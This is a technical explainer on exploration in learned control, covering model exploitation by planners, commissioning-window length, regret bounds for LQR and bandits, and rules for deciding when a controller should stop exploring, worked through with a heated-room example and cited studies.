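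Suppose the planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's prediction for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan it picks looks 2.5 units better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is 3.2 units, so a more thorough search makes the error larger.

Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), which covers repairing learned models, describes it as the central vulnerability of methods that learn a model and then plan with it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that model errors are especially troublesome inside an optimisation.

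*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that handles a cube. In some failed attempts, the gripper missed the cube, but the learned model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search could not have helped, because the predictions were wrong.

The researchers instead ran the planner, recorded what happened, refitted the model to those records and retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, which went through this process twice. They could not say when the problem would recur. The repair also needs failures to learn from, which do little harm in a simulator but would affect the occupants of a real building.

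According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), some mistakes of this kind are almost unavoidable. The paper calls a model exploitable if some policy, or rule for choosing actions, does better than another in the model but worse on the real plant. It proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and trivial cases where every policy is equally good. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

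A wrong ranking may do little harm, and the theorem does not quantify the loss. In the room with free heating, an estimate of 1.1 for b makes a gain of −0.82 look better than −0.9, when −0.9 is actually better by only 0.7%.

A second theorem in the paper deals with the size of the mistake and is more useful. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst error in the probability of any event at the next step. Then no pair of policies can be misranked by more than ε in both the model and the real plant, provided the planner looks no further ahead than

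H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here H is an effective number of steps, because the planner gives less weight to later rewards. With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

The formula is hard to apply directly because it covers only plants with finitely many states and actions, and because δ is the worst error over all of them, including those the controller never tried during commissioning.

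### Misplaced confidence

Estimates of a model's uncertainty should help a planner avoid plans that depend on guesswork, but they are usually valid only if the model has the right general form. The standard error of 2/√N, for example, is correct only if the radiator's effect is proportional to u. If the radiator cannot deliver more than two units of heat, an experiment with half-unit steps will not reveal this, and more data of the same kind will only shrink the standard error.

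Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a car on bumpy ground. The ground's height follows a cosine wave, but one stretch has no measurements. A regression that uses suitable periodic functions predicts the height across this gap reliably. A Gaussian process, a more flexible method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, does so too, although its uncertainty is larger in the gap. Both methods can give wrong, overconfident predictions if their functions or settings are unsuitable. For neural networks, they consider getting reliable uncertainty estimates at all to be still a non-trivial problem.

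### What the window did not cover

A commissioning period can leave gaps if the controller tries too few inputs or if the conditions around the plant change after the switch.

Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026), in *BuilDyn*, tested the effect of the inputs in a simulated building. They trained two neural networks of the same kind, each on a different year-long record. In one record, an ordinary controller held the building at 22 °C, and in the other, the heating repeatedly ramped between its minimum and maximum. They then started the building from various indoor temperatures on a February night, applied heating levels from off to full power, and checked whether each network correctly predicted if the temperature would rise or fall over the next 15 minutes.

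The network trained on ordinary operation correctly predicted whether the building would warm or cool 76% of the time, and the one trained on ramps 96%. A planner using the first network would therefore expect the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. In unfamiliar conditions, the predictions of networks trained without excitation often reverted to values typical of their training data. The test covers a single building and only one step ahead, and Koch and colleagues say they have examined extrapolation to unfamiliar conditions only superficially.

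Data from more buildings did not make up for narrow inputs. Koch and colleagues also tested a general model from *Thermal-GEMs* (2026), trained on many buildings under ordinary control. It got the direction right only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. *Very Exciting* (2026) proposes training a general model on excited data instead and using it to control a building outside the training data. If this works widely, most of the experimenting could happen elsewhere, and a new building might need only a short commissioning period.

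The seasons are harder to deal with, because no choice of inputs in February can produce July weather. *Adapting to Change* (2025) tracked the prediction errors of models for eight buildings and found that the errors varied with the seasons under every updating method, even monthly refitting. This is probably because the heating and its setpoint largely determine indoor temperature in winter, while the weather does so in summer. A model trained from scratch did worst in its first year, before its training data covered every season.

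*Thermal-GEMs* treats the season as a source of bias in testing, so it fits and tests its models separately in four parts of the year and averages the results. An engineer with a single commissioning period can't do this.

Lengthening the window may not help much. In *House Thermal Model Estimation*, Shankar, Gaikwad and Dubey (2025) fitted simple physical models of a simulated house to 21 days of data from each season in turn. Using more than 21 days did not significantly improve the predictions, but it required more computation and made it harder for the fitting to converge.

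A seasonal change alone can destabilise the heated room. Let u now be the radiator valve opening, and suppose the boiler follows a heating curve, sending hotter water in cold weather, so that the same opening delivers more heat in winter. If b is 0.45 in spring and 1 in winter, a controller commissioned in spring with a perfect estimate uses a gain of −2. In winter, the room's coefficient becomes −1.1, and the temperature swings grow without bound. A controller commissioned in winter uses a gain of −0.9 and is only slow in spring, when the coefficient is about 0.5. For a room like this one, it would be safer to commission when the heating has its strongest effect.

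### Remedies and their limits

Replanning at every step is the most common protection, and it can work well. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a planner that used a learned model to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each, so the planner was probably not exploiting errors in the model. The paper attributes this to replanning and a short planning horizon, which fits the safe-horizon theorem. However, it made this comparison on only one task.

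Replanning corrects for disturbances but not for a wrong estimate of what the inputs do. The controller in the heated room recalculates its action at every step. With b̂ = 0.4, it measures each overshoot accurately, then applies the same wrong estimate and overshoots by more in the other direction. Frequent feedback causes the instability here. If the controller had made one correction and stopped, the room would have settled by itself.

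An ensemble is a set of models fitted to the same data, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a similar set to check safety, sampling many plausible dynamics models and accepting a policy only if it meets a tightened constraint in every one. The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the real plant, and the number of samples needed for that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a plant with one state variable needs about 440 samples for 95% confidence, an equally uncertain plant with four needs about 1.5 billion.

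The researchers found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They use ensembles of neural networks for larger problems, but their proof covers only Gaussian processes, and it requires a known limit on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe from the start. The members of an ensemble usually share the same general form and learn from the same data, so they can all agree on a wrong prediction.

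Robust margins keep the plant some distance inside its limits, and Schoellig and colleagues show their drawback with the car, whose speed must not exceed 0.6. When the planner ignored its uncertainty, the car broke the limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but raised the cost. With extra measurements from the stretch of ground missing from the record, the same margin gave a lower cost and no violations. Exploration can therefore make up for its own drawbacks after the switch by allowing smaller margins.

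A safety margin based on the model's reported uncertainty is too small wherever the model is overconfident, and one based on worst-case errors is often too conservative to be practical.

A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the plant. One common type searches for a backup plan that would keep the plant within its constraints after the proposed action and bring it to a region where a simple controller can hold it safely. If such a plan exists, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter changes the action as little as needed for one to exist. An engineer can add this filter to any controller, including a neural network, but it needs a model to predict what the backup plan would do. The filter's safety guarantee holds only while the model's error stays within the assumed bounds.

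The heated room has a backup that avoids this difficulty. If the temperature strays too far from its target, the filter can return the radiator to its steady setting, and the room will recover whatever the value of b. This would not work for a plant that is unstable when left alone, so its backup controller has to rely on some knowledge of how the plant responds.

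## How long the window should last

Every extra step of exploration makes the fitted model more accurate, but the system performs worse during that step than it would under normal control. A designer who can quantify both effects can calculate the best window length, and for LQR the calculation takes only a few lines.

### Balancing the two costs

Suppose each step of exploration costs c more than a step under the best controller. After N steps the controller switches to certainty equivalence and freezes its model. Once the model error is small, the extra cost of such a controller is proportional to the square of that error, as the last section explained, so it loses about C/N at every remaining step. The constant C depends on the plant and the experiment. Total regret over T steps is

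R(N) = c·N + (C/N)·(T − N) ≈ c·N + C·T/N

Setting the derivative, c − C·T/N², to zero gives the best window and its regret:

N\* = √(C·T/c), R(N\*) = 2·√(c·C·T)

At this length the controller loses as much during the window as in all the steps that follow it.

If c = 1, C = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the best window is 10,000 steps. With 30-second steps, like those on Google's server floor, T is almost a year.

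| Window | Duration | Cost of exploring | Later loss | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 steps | 3 hours | 360 | 277,800 | 278,100 |
| 2,500 | 21 hours | 2,500 | 40,000 | 42,500 |
| 5,000 | 42 hours | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 7 days | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 40,000 | 14 days | 40,000 | 2,500 | 42,500 |

Halving or doubling the best window adds only 25% to the regret. In general, a window that is r times too long or too short multiplies the regret by (r + 1/r)/2. The designer can be even less precise about C, because N\* depends on the square root of C. An estimate of C four times too high also adds only 25%, and one wrong by a factor of a hundred makes the regret about five times as large.

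The values of c and C here are invented for easy arithmetic, and the answer depends heavily on their ratio. Three hours would be the ideal window for a million steps if C/c were 0.13 instead of 100. In the heated room with the cost x² + u², the ratio can be smaller still, and it depends on how the controller explores:

| Exploration in the room | c | C | Best window | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
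| Random heat of variance 1, no feedback | 10 | 0.28 | 170 steps | 3,360 |
| The rule u = −0.5·x plus random heat of variance 1 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 580 | 2,870 |
| The same rule plus random heat of variance 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 3,030 | 1,530 |

The gentlest experiment needs the longest window but has the lowest regret. While a good feedback rule is running, ordinary disturbances are enough to estimate the closed-loop coefficient, and added heat is needed only to separate a from b. An operator who already has a decent controller may therefore do better with a day of mild experiments than with an hour and a half of aggressive ones.

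T is the number of steps for which the controller will use the model, which may be far fewer than the number of steps in the plant's lifetime. If the building in the first table needed a new model every quarter, each window would last 5,000 steps and the regret for the year would double to 40,000.

### Stability comes first

The C/N formula holds only after the model has passed the accuracy threshold for stability. For a short horizon, the formula can give a window that ends before the model reaches that threshold.

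In the room with free heating, the controller knows a and explores with half-unit steps to learn b. Here c is about 5.6 and C about 3.2. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, the formula gives a window of 24 steps and a regret of about 270. The earlier calculation showed that windows this short produce an unstable controller about 9% of the time. The formula leaves out the regret from such failures, which keeps growing for the rest of the horizon and would far exceed the regret it includes.

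A window of 330 steps reduces the chance of instability to one in a million, but it raises total regret to about 1,850, nearly seven times the formula's figure. Almost all of that regret comes from exploring to make the controller more reliable rather than to improve the gain. For horizons longer than about 190,000 steps, the formula gives a window of more than 330 steps, so stability no longer determines the length.

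The designer should calculate both the window needed for stability and the window that minimises regret, then use the longer one. In this room, roughly every 65 further steps reduce the chance of instability tenfold, so the window needed for stability grows as the logarithm of the reliability required. The window that minimises regret grows as the square root of T. A fallback controller that takes over when the temperature strays too far would make failures less harmful, which would shorten the window needed for stability.

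### When the gap shrinks more slowly

If the later loss per step shrinks only as D/√N, where D is another constant, total regret is c·N + D·T/√N. The best window is then (D·T/(2c))^(2/3) steps long, and the regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

The difference matters mainly over long horizons. With c = 1 and D = 1, the best window for a million steps is 6,300 steps, which gives a regret of 18,900, slightly less than in the example with C = 100. For a hundred million steps, the regret is about 407,000, compared with 200,000 when the loss shrinks as C/N.

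The guarantee for Dean and colleagues' robust design is of this slower kind, and so is the one that Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* for a learner that cannot see the plant's state. In their setting, each reward depends on the current action and on a hidden state influenced by past actions, as when earlier recommendations shape a user's present tastes. The learner explores with random inputs of plus or minus one, estimates how past actions affect the reward, then computes a complete sequence of actions and carries it out without feedback. Exploration adds regret proportional to the window's length, and each later step adds regret proportional to one over the square root of that length. Balancing the two gives a window and a total regret that both grow as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

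*Regret Minimization in Partially Observable Linear Quadratic Control* gives the same rate for a controller that uses feedback. Its window lasts T^(2/3) steps and must meet an explicit minimum, which is a short start-up plus the longest of nine periods that each secure a different kind of accuracy. The guarantee therefore applies only if the horizon T is at least that minimum to the power 3/2. For a plant with a minimum of 10,000 steps, T must be at least a million.

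The slower rate may come from the method of proof rather than from the plants. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* proves that the extra cost is proportional to the squared model error even when the state is hidden. If the estimates improve as 1/√N, a single window should reach √T with a hidden state too.

### The bandit argument against separate phases

The calculation so far assumes that the controller explores once and then stops. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves that in a simple bandit problem this plan is always worse in the long run than mixing exploration with use.

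Their example is a company choosing between two website layouts. Each visit brings a normally distributed reward with variance 1, and the average rewards of the two layouts differ by an unknown or known gap Δ. Every visit to the worse layout adds Δ to the regret. For long horizons, the lowest regret the company can achieve is approximately a constant times log(T)/Δ, and the constant depends on how it is allowed to explore:

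| | Choosing afresh at every visit | Window that ends when the data are clear | Window of fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gap unknown | 2 | 4 | no workable length |

With a gap of 0.2 and a million visits, log(T)/Δ is about 69. If the company knows the gap, the leading terms are about 276 for a fixed window, 69 for a data-driven window and 35 with no separate window.

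The factor of 4 for a fixed window comes from a short calculation. If the company shows each layout n times, the chance that the worse one looks better falls roughly as e^(−nΔ²/4). The company could lose ΔT over the rest of the horizon if it chooses wrongly, so n must be large enough to reduce that chance to about 1/T, which means n = 4·log(T)/Δ². The company loses Δ on each of the n visits to the worse layout, for a total of 4·log(T)/Δ.

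A data-driven window is shorter because the company can stop early when the results are clear. The company uses Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test, which stops once the evidence for either layout crosses a threshold. On average, the test takes a quarter as many visits as a fixed-length test of the same reliability.

If the company reconsiders its choice of layout at every visit, the regret halves again. A layout can look better at first and turn out to be worse, and a company that has already committed to it cannot go back. Garivier and colleagues prove that no strategy with a single window can avoid this factor of two, whether or not the company knows the gap.

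A fixed window also fails when the gap Δ is unknown, because the right length is proportional to 1/Δ². A gap of 0.02 needs roughly a hundred times as many visits as a gap of 0.2, and the company can't tell in advance which it faces.

The result depends on several premises, some of which matter more than others:

- **Equal exploration.** The company must alternate between the layouts during the window. Without this rule there would be no lower bound to prove, because a strategy that chose afresh at every visit and never stopped would count as one long exploration. Garivier and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that alternating is the most efficient way to tell two such layouts apart.
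- **Two options.** With more options, the penalty for a single window can be smaller. If there are ten and the nine worse ones are equally bad, a good data-driven window costs at most a third more than the best strategy. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the full factor of two returns when two options are much better than all the others.
- **A long horizon.** In their simulations with a gap of 0.2, the strategies ranked as the theory predicts over long horizons but not over short ones. The data-driven window for an unknown gap did very well until TΔ² was much larger than 10, which means well beyond 250 visits.
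- **A fixed gap.** The constants describe what happens as T grows while Δ stays the same. If the gap can be as small as an adversary likes, the guarantees are almost identical, at 32√T for the data-driven window and 33√T for choosing afresh, plus a small term for the gap itself.

*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives another reason not to use the constants as forecasts. On data sets that included movie ratings, bandit algorithms that are optimal in the long run had less regret than the theoretical limit at every horizon tested, so the limit overstates the exploration needed over practical horizons.

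### Does the argument apply to control?

A layout is either right or wrong, and the chance of choosing a wrong one falls exponentially with the length of the test, so log T visits are enough. A fitted controller is almost always slightly wrong, and its loss falls only as 1/N, where N is the length of the window, so the window should be of order √T. Choosing the wrong layout loses the full gap at every visit. A slightly wrong gain adds almost no loss, but a badly wrong one can destabilise the plant.

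Mixing exploration with use halves the regret in bandits, but in control it cannot beat √T when both matrices of the plant are unknown. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved this in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, after some researchers had conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as a logarithm. They showed that, for any given algorithm, almost every such plant has another nearby on which the algorithm's regret is of order √T.

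Their proof uses the ambiguity in the room's logs. Data collected under the best gain for one plant fit a second plant equally well, but the second plant needs a different gain. A controller that does well on both has to distinguish between them, which requires deviating from the first plant's best gain.

The same trade-off appears however the controller spreads those deviations over time. Let E be the sum of their squares. The deviations add regret in proportion to E and the remaining model error adds regret in proportion to T/E, so the total is smallest when E is of order √T. A controller in a bandit problem can avoid much of this regret because it learns more about the better-looking option each time it uses it. In LQR, however, the controller learns nothing about the combination of coefficients that matters by using the best-looking gain.

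A single window can therefore reach the optimal rate, and so can noise that fades gradually. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient* derives the fading schedule the same way as the window. Added noise of variance σ² adds about T·σ² to the regret, and model error adds about 1/σ². The best variance falls as one over the square root of time, giving regret of order √T. For a robust controller whose loss is proportional to the model error itself, the best variance falls more slowly, as one over the cube root of time, giving regret of order T^(2/3). In both cases, the exponents match those for a single window.

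OSLO, an existing algorithm with regret of order √T, works much like a single window. Abeille and Lazaric (2020), in *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation*, point out that it needs an initial identification phase of order √T. They argue that this effectively makes it an explore-then-commit strategy, with regret dominated by the initial phase. They consider this a weakness, but √T is still the best possible rate.

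The optimal regret also grows with the plant's size. Simchowitz and Foster found that it is proportional to the number of inputs and to the square root of the number of states, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of inputs would therefore double the regret, while doubling the number of states would increase it by about 41%.

### Which schedule has the smaller constant

Both schedules have the same rate, so any disadvantage of a single window must be in the constant. Colin, Hjalmarsson and Bombois (2022), in *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization in some adaptive control problems*, found that the single window has the advantage when the horizon is known.

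One approximation treats regret as the power of the added excitation plus the loss from model error, summed over every step, with the controller refitting its model throughout. In this approximation, moving a given amount of excitation to an earlier step leaves the excitation term unchanged and improves the model at every step in between. The optimal plan is therefore to put all the excitation into the first step or to use none. Using none is best when ordinary operation is informative and the horizon is too short for an experiment to reduce regret by more than it adds. The initial burst is best when ordinary operation leaves some part of the plant hidden, as it usually does in LQR.

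A simplified case shows the size of the advantage. Suppose ordinary operation gives no information about the relevant coefficient, each unit of excitation power adds one unit of regret, and the loss at each step is C divided by the total power used so far. Over T steps, a single initial burst of the best size has a regret of 2√(C·T). Noise that fades as one over the square root of time has a regret of at least 2√2·√(C·T), which is 41% more. With C = 100 and a million steps, the regret is 20,000 for the burst and at least 28,300 for the fading noise.

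The fading schedule does not require the designer to know T, but the burst remains better even with a rough guess at T. In the simplified model, the guess would have to be wrong by a factor of almost six before the fading schedule did as well. Both schedules need a good estimate of C to reach their lowest regret, but not to reach the √T rate.

The burst is unrealistic for most plants. In the example, it would have a power of 10,000 in a single step, which requires an input a hundred times as large as one with unit power. A valve or a radiator cannot do this, so the designer has to spread the power over a window. Exploring early then means making that window as short as the plant's limits allow. The calculation also uses the plant's true parameters, which the designer does not know, and Colin and colleagues made several approximations to reach it, though their simulations supported the conclusion.

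*Regret Minimization in Scalar, Static, Non-linear Optimization Problems* (2024) studies a simpler setting, in which the response to an input does not depend on earlier inputs. It tuned several exploration schedules for a horizon of 50 steps and compared them in 1,000 simulated runs. Exploring immediately led to higher regret than not exploring at first, but to lower regret after only half the horizon. When the rate at which the noise faded was also tuned, the resulting power was −20 instead of the usual −0.5, which leaves almost no noise after the first step. With the power held at −0.5, the best amount of noise was zero. Inputs that jumped between two fixed values led to much lower regret than normally distributed ones.

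Fading noise also disturbs every input equally, whether or not the task depends on that input. Abeille and Lazaric criticise this weakness in random windows. Their alternative is optimism, where the controller acts as if the most favourable plausible model were true, so it tends to test the possibilities that would matter most. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) instead adds an exploration bonus to the design problem, which keeps the computation simple.

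Most of these methods start with a stabilising controller or a plant that is stable without one. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) proves a √T bound for an adaptive controller that needs neither. Such a controller could remove one of the hardest requirements for commissioning an unstable plant, though a bound on total cost alone does not guarantee that the plant stays within its limits.

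### Exploring a second time

In bandits, the factor of two comes from having only one chance to explore. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, proved that a second exploration removes it. For two website layouts, their method has four stages:

1. Show both layouts equally often for a short time.
2. Use the better-looking one for long enough to measure its average reward very accurately.
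3. Go back to the rejected layout and show only that one until the comparison is clear.
4. Use the winner for the rest of the horizon.

The opening test can be short because a mistake there lasts only until stage 3. If the company knows the gap, the test's length grows only as log log T, so it adds almost nothing to the regret in the long run. By stage 3 the company knows the chosen layout's average reward almost exactly, and the only significant error is in its estimate for the rejected layout. In an ordinary window, the company compares two uncertain averages.

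The double scheme reaches the constants 1/2 for a known gap and 2 for an unknown gap, the same as choosing afresh at every visit. A variant needs only a fixed number of rounds of data analysis, however long the horizon, which matters when results arrive slowly, as in clinical trials. It would also suit an operator who can schedule a few experiments but does not want a controller that might experiment at any time.

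In LQR, more phases cannot improve on the √T rate, but they can remove the need to know T. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. After an initial burn-in, it refits the model and lowers the noise level at the start of each epoch. It has no long undisturbed stretch like stage 2, so it is closer to fading noise than to a series of commissioning periods. A building operator could approximate it by running short experiments at growing intervals, and would have to decide from the data when to end each one.

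### When a short warm-up is enough

Some plants need far less exploration. Vignola and colleagues prove that certainty equivalence without added noise, after a short warm-up, can have expected regret of order log² T. The result requires controller identifiability, which means that any model error that can't be detected while the best controller runs doesn't harm its performance. Going from a million steps to a hundred million multiplies √T by ten but log² T by only about 1.8.

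The warm-up has to make the model accurate enough for a stable controller, and ordinary operation then supplies the rest of the information. The warm-up must be more reliable when the horizon T is longer, although the accuracy required stays the same. A failed warm-up can cause losses for the whole horizon, so a fixed 1% chance of failure would add regret in proportion to T. Vignola and colleagues therefore reduce the chance of failure to 1/T², which takes a warm-up of order log T, the same growth as in the room's stability calculation.

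As a further precaution, the algorithm returns permanently to its original stabilising gain if the state or the new gain becomes too large, or if the fitted model has no valid solution. It still needs to know T, although Vignola and colleagues expect future work can remove this requirement.

The result depends on updating the model after the warm-up. A controller that froze its model after log T steps would incur regret of order 1/log T at every later step, for a total of order T/log T, which is much worse than √T.

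The designer usually cannot check controller identifiability in advance because it depends on the unknown plant, but prior knowledge sometimes establishes it. Vignola and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole, with no penalty on force. Here the pole's length fixes the ratio between the force's effects on the cart and on the pole, and knowing that ratio is enough for identifiability. They ran two learners for 700,000 steps, with a warm-up of 2,000. Regret grew in line with the logarithmic bound for the learner given the ratio, and visibly faster for the learner that estimated both effects. The warm-up length was a practical choice because the theorem's constants are too conservative to use.

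Free inputs alone do not guarantee the fast rate. Vignola and colleagues construct a family of plants with no input penalty on which every algorithm still has worst-case regret of order √T. The best controllers for these plants use inputs so small that they reveal very little about the plant. The constant in this lower bound is tiny, and the bound rises above zero only after about 44 million steps, so it is evidence about the rate rather than about the regret a user would see.

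In the heated room, where heating has a cost, knowing the radiator's strength from its data sheet is enough to achieve the fast rate. An operator who knows it and lets the controller keep updating its model can shorten the window from order √T to order log T.

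## Rules for ending exploration

The best length for the exploration window depends on quantities such as C, which the designer can only estimate beforehand. Data from the experiment improve those estimates, so many controllers use the data to decide when to stop exploring. There are four main kinds of rule.

| Rule | Exploration ends when | What the designer must supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
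| Fixed clock | a set number of steps has passed | estimates of C, c and T | ends on time even if the data are inadequate |
| Model uncertainty | predictions are accurate to within a tolerance | a valid error bound and the tolerance | continues over details that do not affect control |
| Expected loss | the chosen controller's expected extra cost is below a tolerance | a list of possible plants with probabilities, and the tolerance | ends too early if the real plant is not on the list |
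| Gap between plans | a cautious plan costs almost as little as a confident one | a valid error bound, a safe set and the tolerance | ends too early if the error bound is too narrow |

Ending exploration after a fixed number of steps, N, is the simplest rule to run, and the operator knows in advance when the disturbance will end. However, the rule ignores the results. If the noise turns out to have twice the expected standard deviation, the controller needs four times as many steps for the same accuracy, but exploration still ends at step N.

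Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, compared a fixed step limit on exploration with a gap rule, using a simulated drone and a simulated racing car. The limit was 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. Regret was about ten times lower with the gap rule on both tasks. The stopping rule may explain only part of that difference, because the controller with the fixed limit explored without regard to the task, while the other gathered data mainly where the task required it.

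Another rule in the same work ends exploration when the controller has no safe plan that would reach a state where its prediction is still uncertain by more than a tolerance. The resulting model is accurate everywhere the controller can safely go, so it would serve for any later task. Prajapat and colleagues consider this rule extremely inefficient for a controller with one known task.

### Uncertainty that does not affect the choice

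Suppose the heated room's controller has only two settings, gentle with a gain of −0.25 and firm with a gain of −0.5. The installer knows the coefficient 0.9 but not the radiator's strength b. The long-run costs, counting x² + u² as before, are:

| Radiator strength b | Gentle | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| 1.4 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| 3.0 | 1.09 | 1.95 |

The installer has no reason to experiment if the firm setting is better whether b is 0.8 or 1.4, even when the two values are equally likely and uncertainty between them is therefore greatest. With random heat of half a unit above or below the steady amount, the installer would need about 100 steps on average to become 99% sure of b, and would then choose the firm setting anyway.

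Now suppose b is 1.4 with probability 90% and 3 with probability 10%. The installer is less uncertain than before, with an entropy of 0.47 bits instead of 1. However, the firm setting now has an expected loss of about 0.09 per step, because it does 0.87 worse than the gentle one if b is 3. A rule that ended exploration once entropy fell to half a bit would stop here but continue in the earlier, harmless case.

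Palanques-Tost, Weiss and Belta (2026), in *Experimental Design for Controller Selection in Synthetic Biology*, base their stopping rule on expected loss for this reason. Their controllers are genetic circuits that regulate living cells. Biologists can build only a limited number of these, so several models of the cell often lead to the same choice. The method gives each model h a probability π(h) and calculates the expected regret of each circuit c:

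R(c) = Σ π(h)·[J(h, best circuit for h) − J(h, c)]

J measures performance, and the sum runs over all the models. The method selects the circuit with the smallest R and stops if that value is below a threshold. Otherwise, it runs the experiment that should reduce the smallest R the most, updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation.

The tests used three simulated systems in which a circuit releases a therapeutic molecule in response to a sign of damage. In one system, the molecule becomes harmful when damage is severe. Choosing experiments by expected loss took an average of 2.9 to 3.6 rounds, depending on the system, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 when choosing them to reduce model uncertainty and 5.6 to 5.8 when choosing them at random. Each method succeeded in at least 47 of 50 runs on every system. All three used the same loss-based stopping rule, so the results show the benefit of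 choosing experiments by expected loss, but not how much the stopping rule saves.

The rule is guaranteed to stop only if, whenever R is above the threshold, some available experiment would reduce R by at least a fixed amount on average. This condition can fail even when experiments are informative. In the room, the firm setting remains the better choice until the probability that b is 3 exceeds about 20%. If that probability starts at 10%, an experiment too weak to raise it that far cannot change the choice, so the calculation gives the experiment no value. Several such experiments together might change the choice, and Palanques-Tost and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one experiment ahead can miss such combinations.

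### Choosing the threshold

A threshold on expected loss does not account for how long the controller will run. In the last section's example, with C = 100 and c = 1, the loss at the end of the best window is √(C·c/T) per step, which is 0.01 for a horizon of a million steps and 0.1 for a horizon of 10,000. With a threshold of 0.01, exploration would take up all 10,000 steps of the shorter horizon.

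Cheng and Huan (2025) show in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* that a fixed threshold can also stop some runs too early and others too late. They simulated a series of experiments whose reward was the information gained minus the cost, and set the threshold at a reward of 1.8. One run stopped after a single experiment and missed larger rewards later. Another never reached the threshold and continued past its best point. A third stopped near its maximum, but only by chance.

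They prove that the best rule is to stop when the value of stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. Applying this rule requires predicting future experiments and the decisions that will follow them. Their algorithm learns to make these predictions from simulations, but straightforward training can teach it to stop too early, so they force it to continue at first and gradually relax this constraint. The algorithm is rewarded for information, so a control engineer would have to reward it for the expected saving in running cost instead.

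A tight tolerance can also require a lot of data. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, for two common classes of smooth nonlinear dynamics, the number of samples needed to guarantee performance within ε of the best grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Halving the tolerance therefore takes at least four times as much data in the worst case, compared with twice as much in LQR.

### Comparing cautious and confident plans

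A gap rule measures how much the controller could still gain from better knowledge. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a simulated district heating network, which pipes hot water from a central station to buildings. The controller sets the temperature of the water leaving the station, and predicts the station's power and the temperature of the water reaching the most distant customer.

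The model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state x from one step to the next:

x(k+1) = φ(x(k), u(k)), y(k) = θᵀ·x(k)

The controller knows the function φ and has to learn only the output weights θ. From its measurements it calculates w(x), a bound on the error of its output prediction when the hidden state is x. At each decision, it does the following:

1. **Update.** It takes a measurement and revises θ and w.
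2. **Make a cautious plan.** The outputs must stay within their limits for every value the error bounds allow. The plan's cost, J_p, includes a surcharge of L·w at each step, where L is the most the cost can change per unit of output.
3. **Make a confident plan.** The controller assumes the most favourable weights that are still plausible. It needs only some of the plausible outputs to respect the limits, with a margin of 2ε. This plan's cost is J_o.
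4. **Explore if the gap is large.** If J_p − J_o exceeds a tolerance ξ, the controller makes a third plan, under the cautious constraints. This one balances running cost against visiting states where w is at least ε. The controller follows it to the first such state, updating the model along the way, and returns to step 1.
5. **Otherwise, pursue the goal.** The controller applies the first action of the cautious plan and returns to step 1.

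The controller keeps making this comparison after the switch, so it starts exploring again if the gap reopens. This could happen if a new temperature target takes the network into unfamiliar conditions.

The surcharge makes J_p an upper bound on the cautious plan's true cost. J_o is a lower bound on the cost of any plan that a fully informed controller could choose while keeping the 2ε margin. If J_p is €105 and J_o is €102, perfect knowledge could save at most €3 over the planning horizon. The controller can then stop exploring, even if some of its weights are still inaccurate.

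### Why exploration must end

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, of which three are especially demanding:

- **Known hidden dynamics.** The designer knows φ exactly, and the controller can read the hidden state. Prediction errors therefore affect only the outputs and do not build up from step to step. Without this assumption, they can grow quickly. If the dynamics can amplify a deviation by 10% per step, the error bound after 24 steps is 88 times the one-step error.
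- **A bounded prior error.** The designer knows a limit on how wrong the initial guess of θ can be.
- **A safe terminal set.** The network starts in a region where a known rule can keep it within its limits. Every cautious plan must end in this region, which may grow as the controller learns but never shrinks.

Boca de Giuli and colleagues also assume that L is finite and that the penalty for uninformative plans is large enough. They then prove that, with high probability, the outputs stay within their limits at all times and every exploration phase ends after a finite number of rounds.

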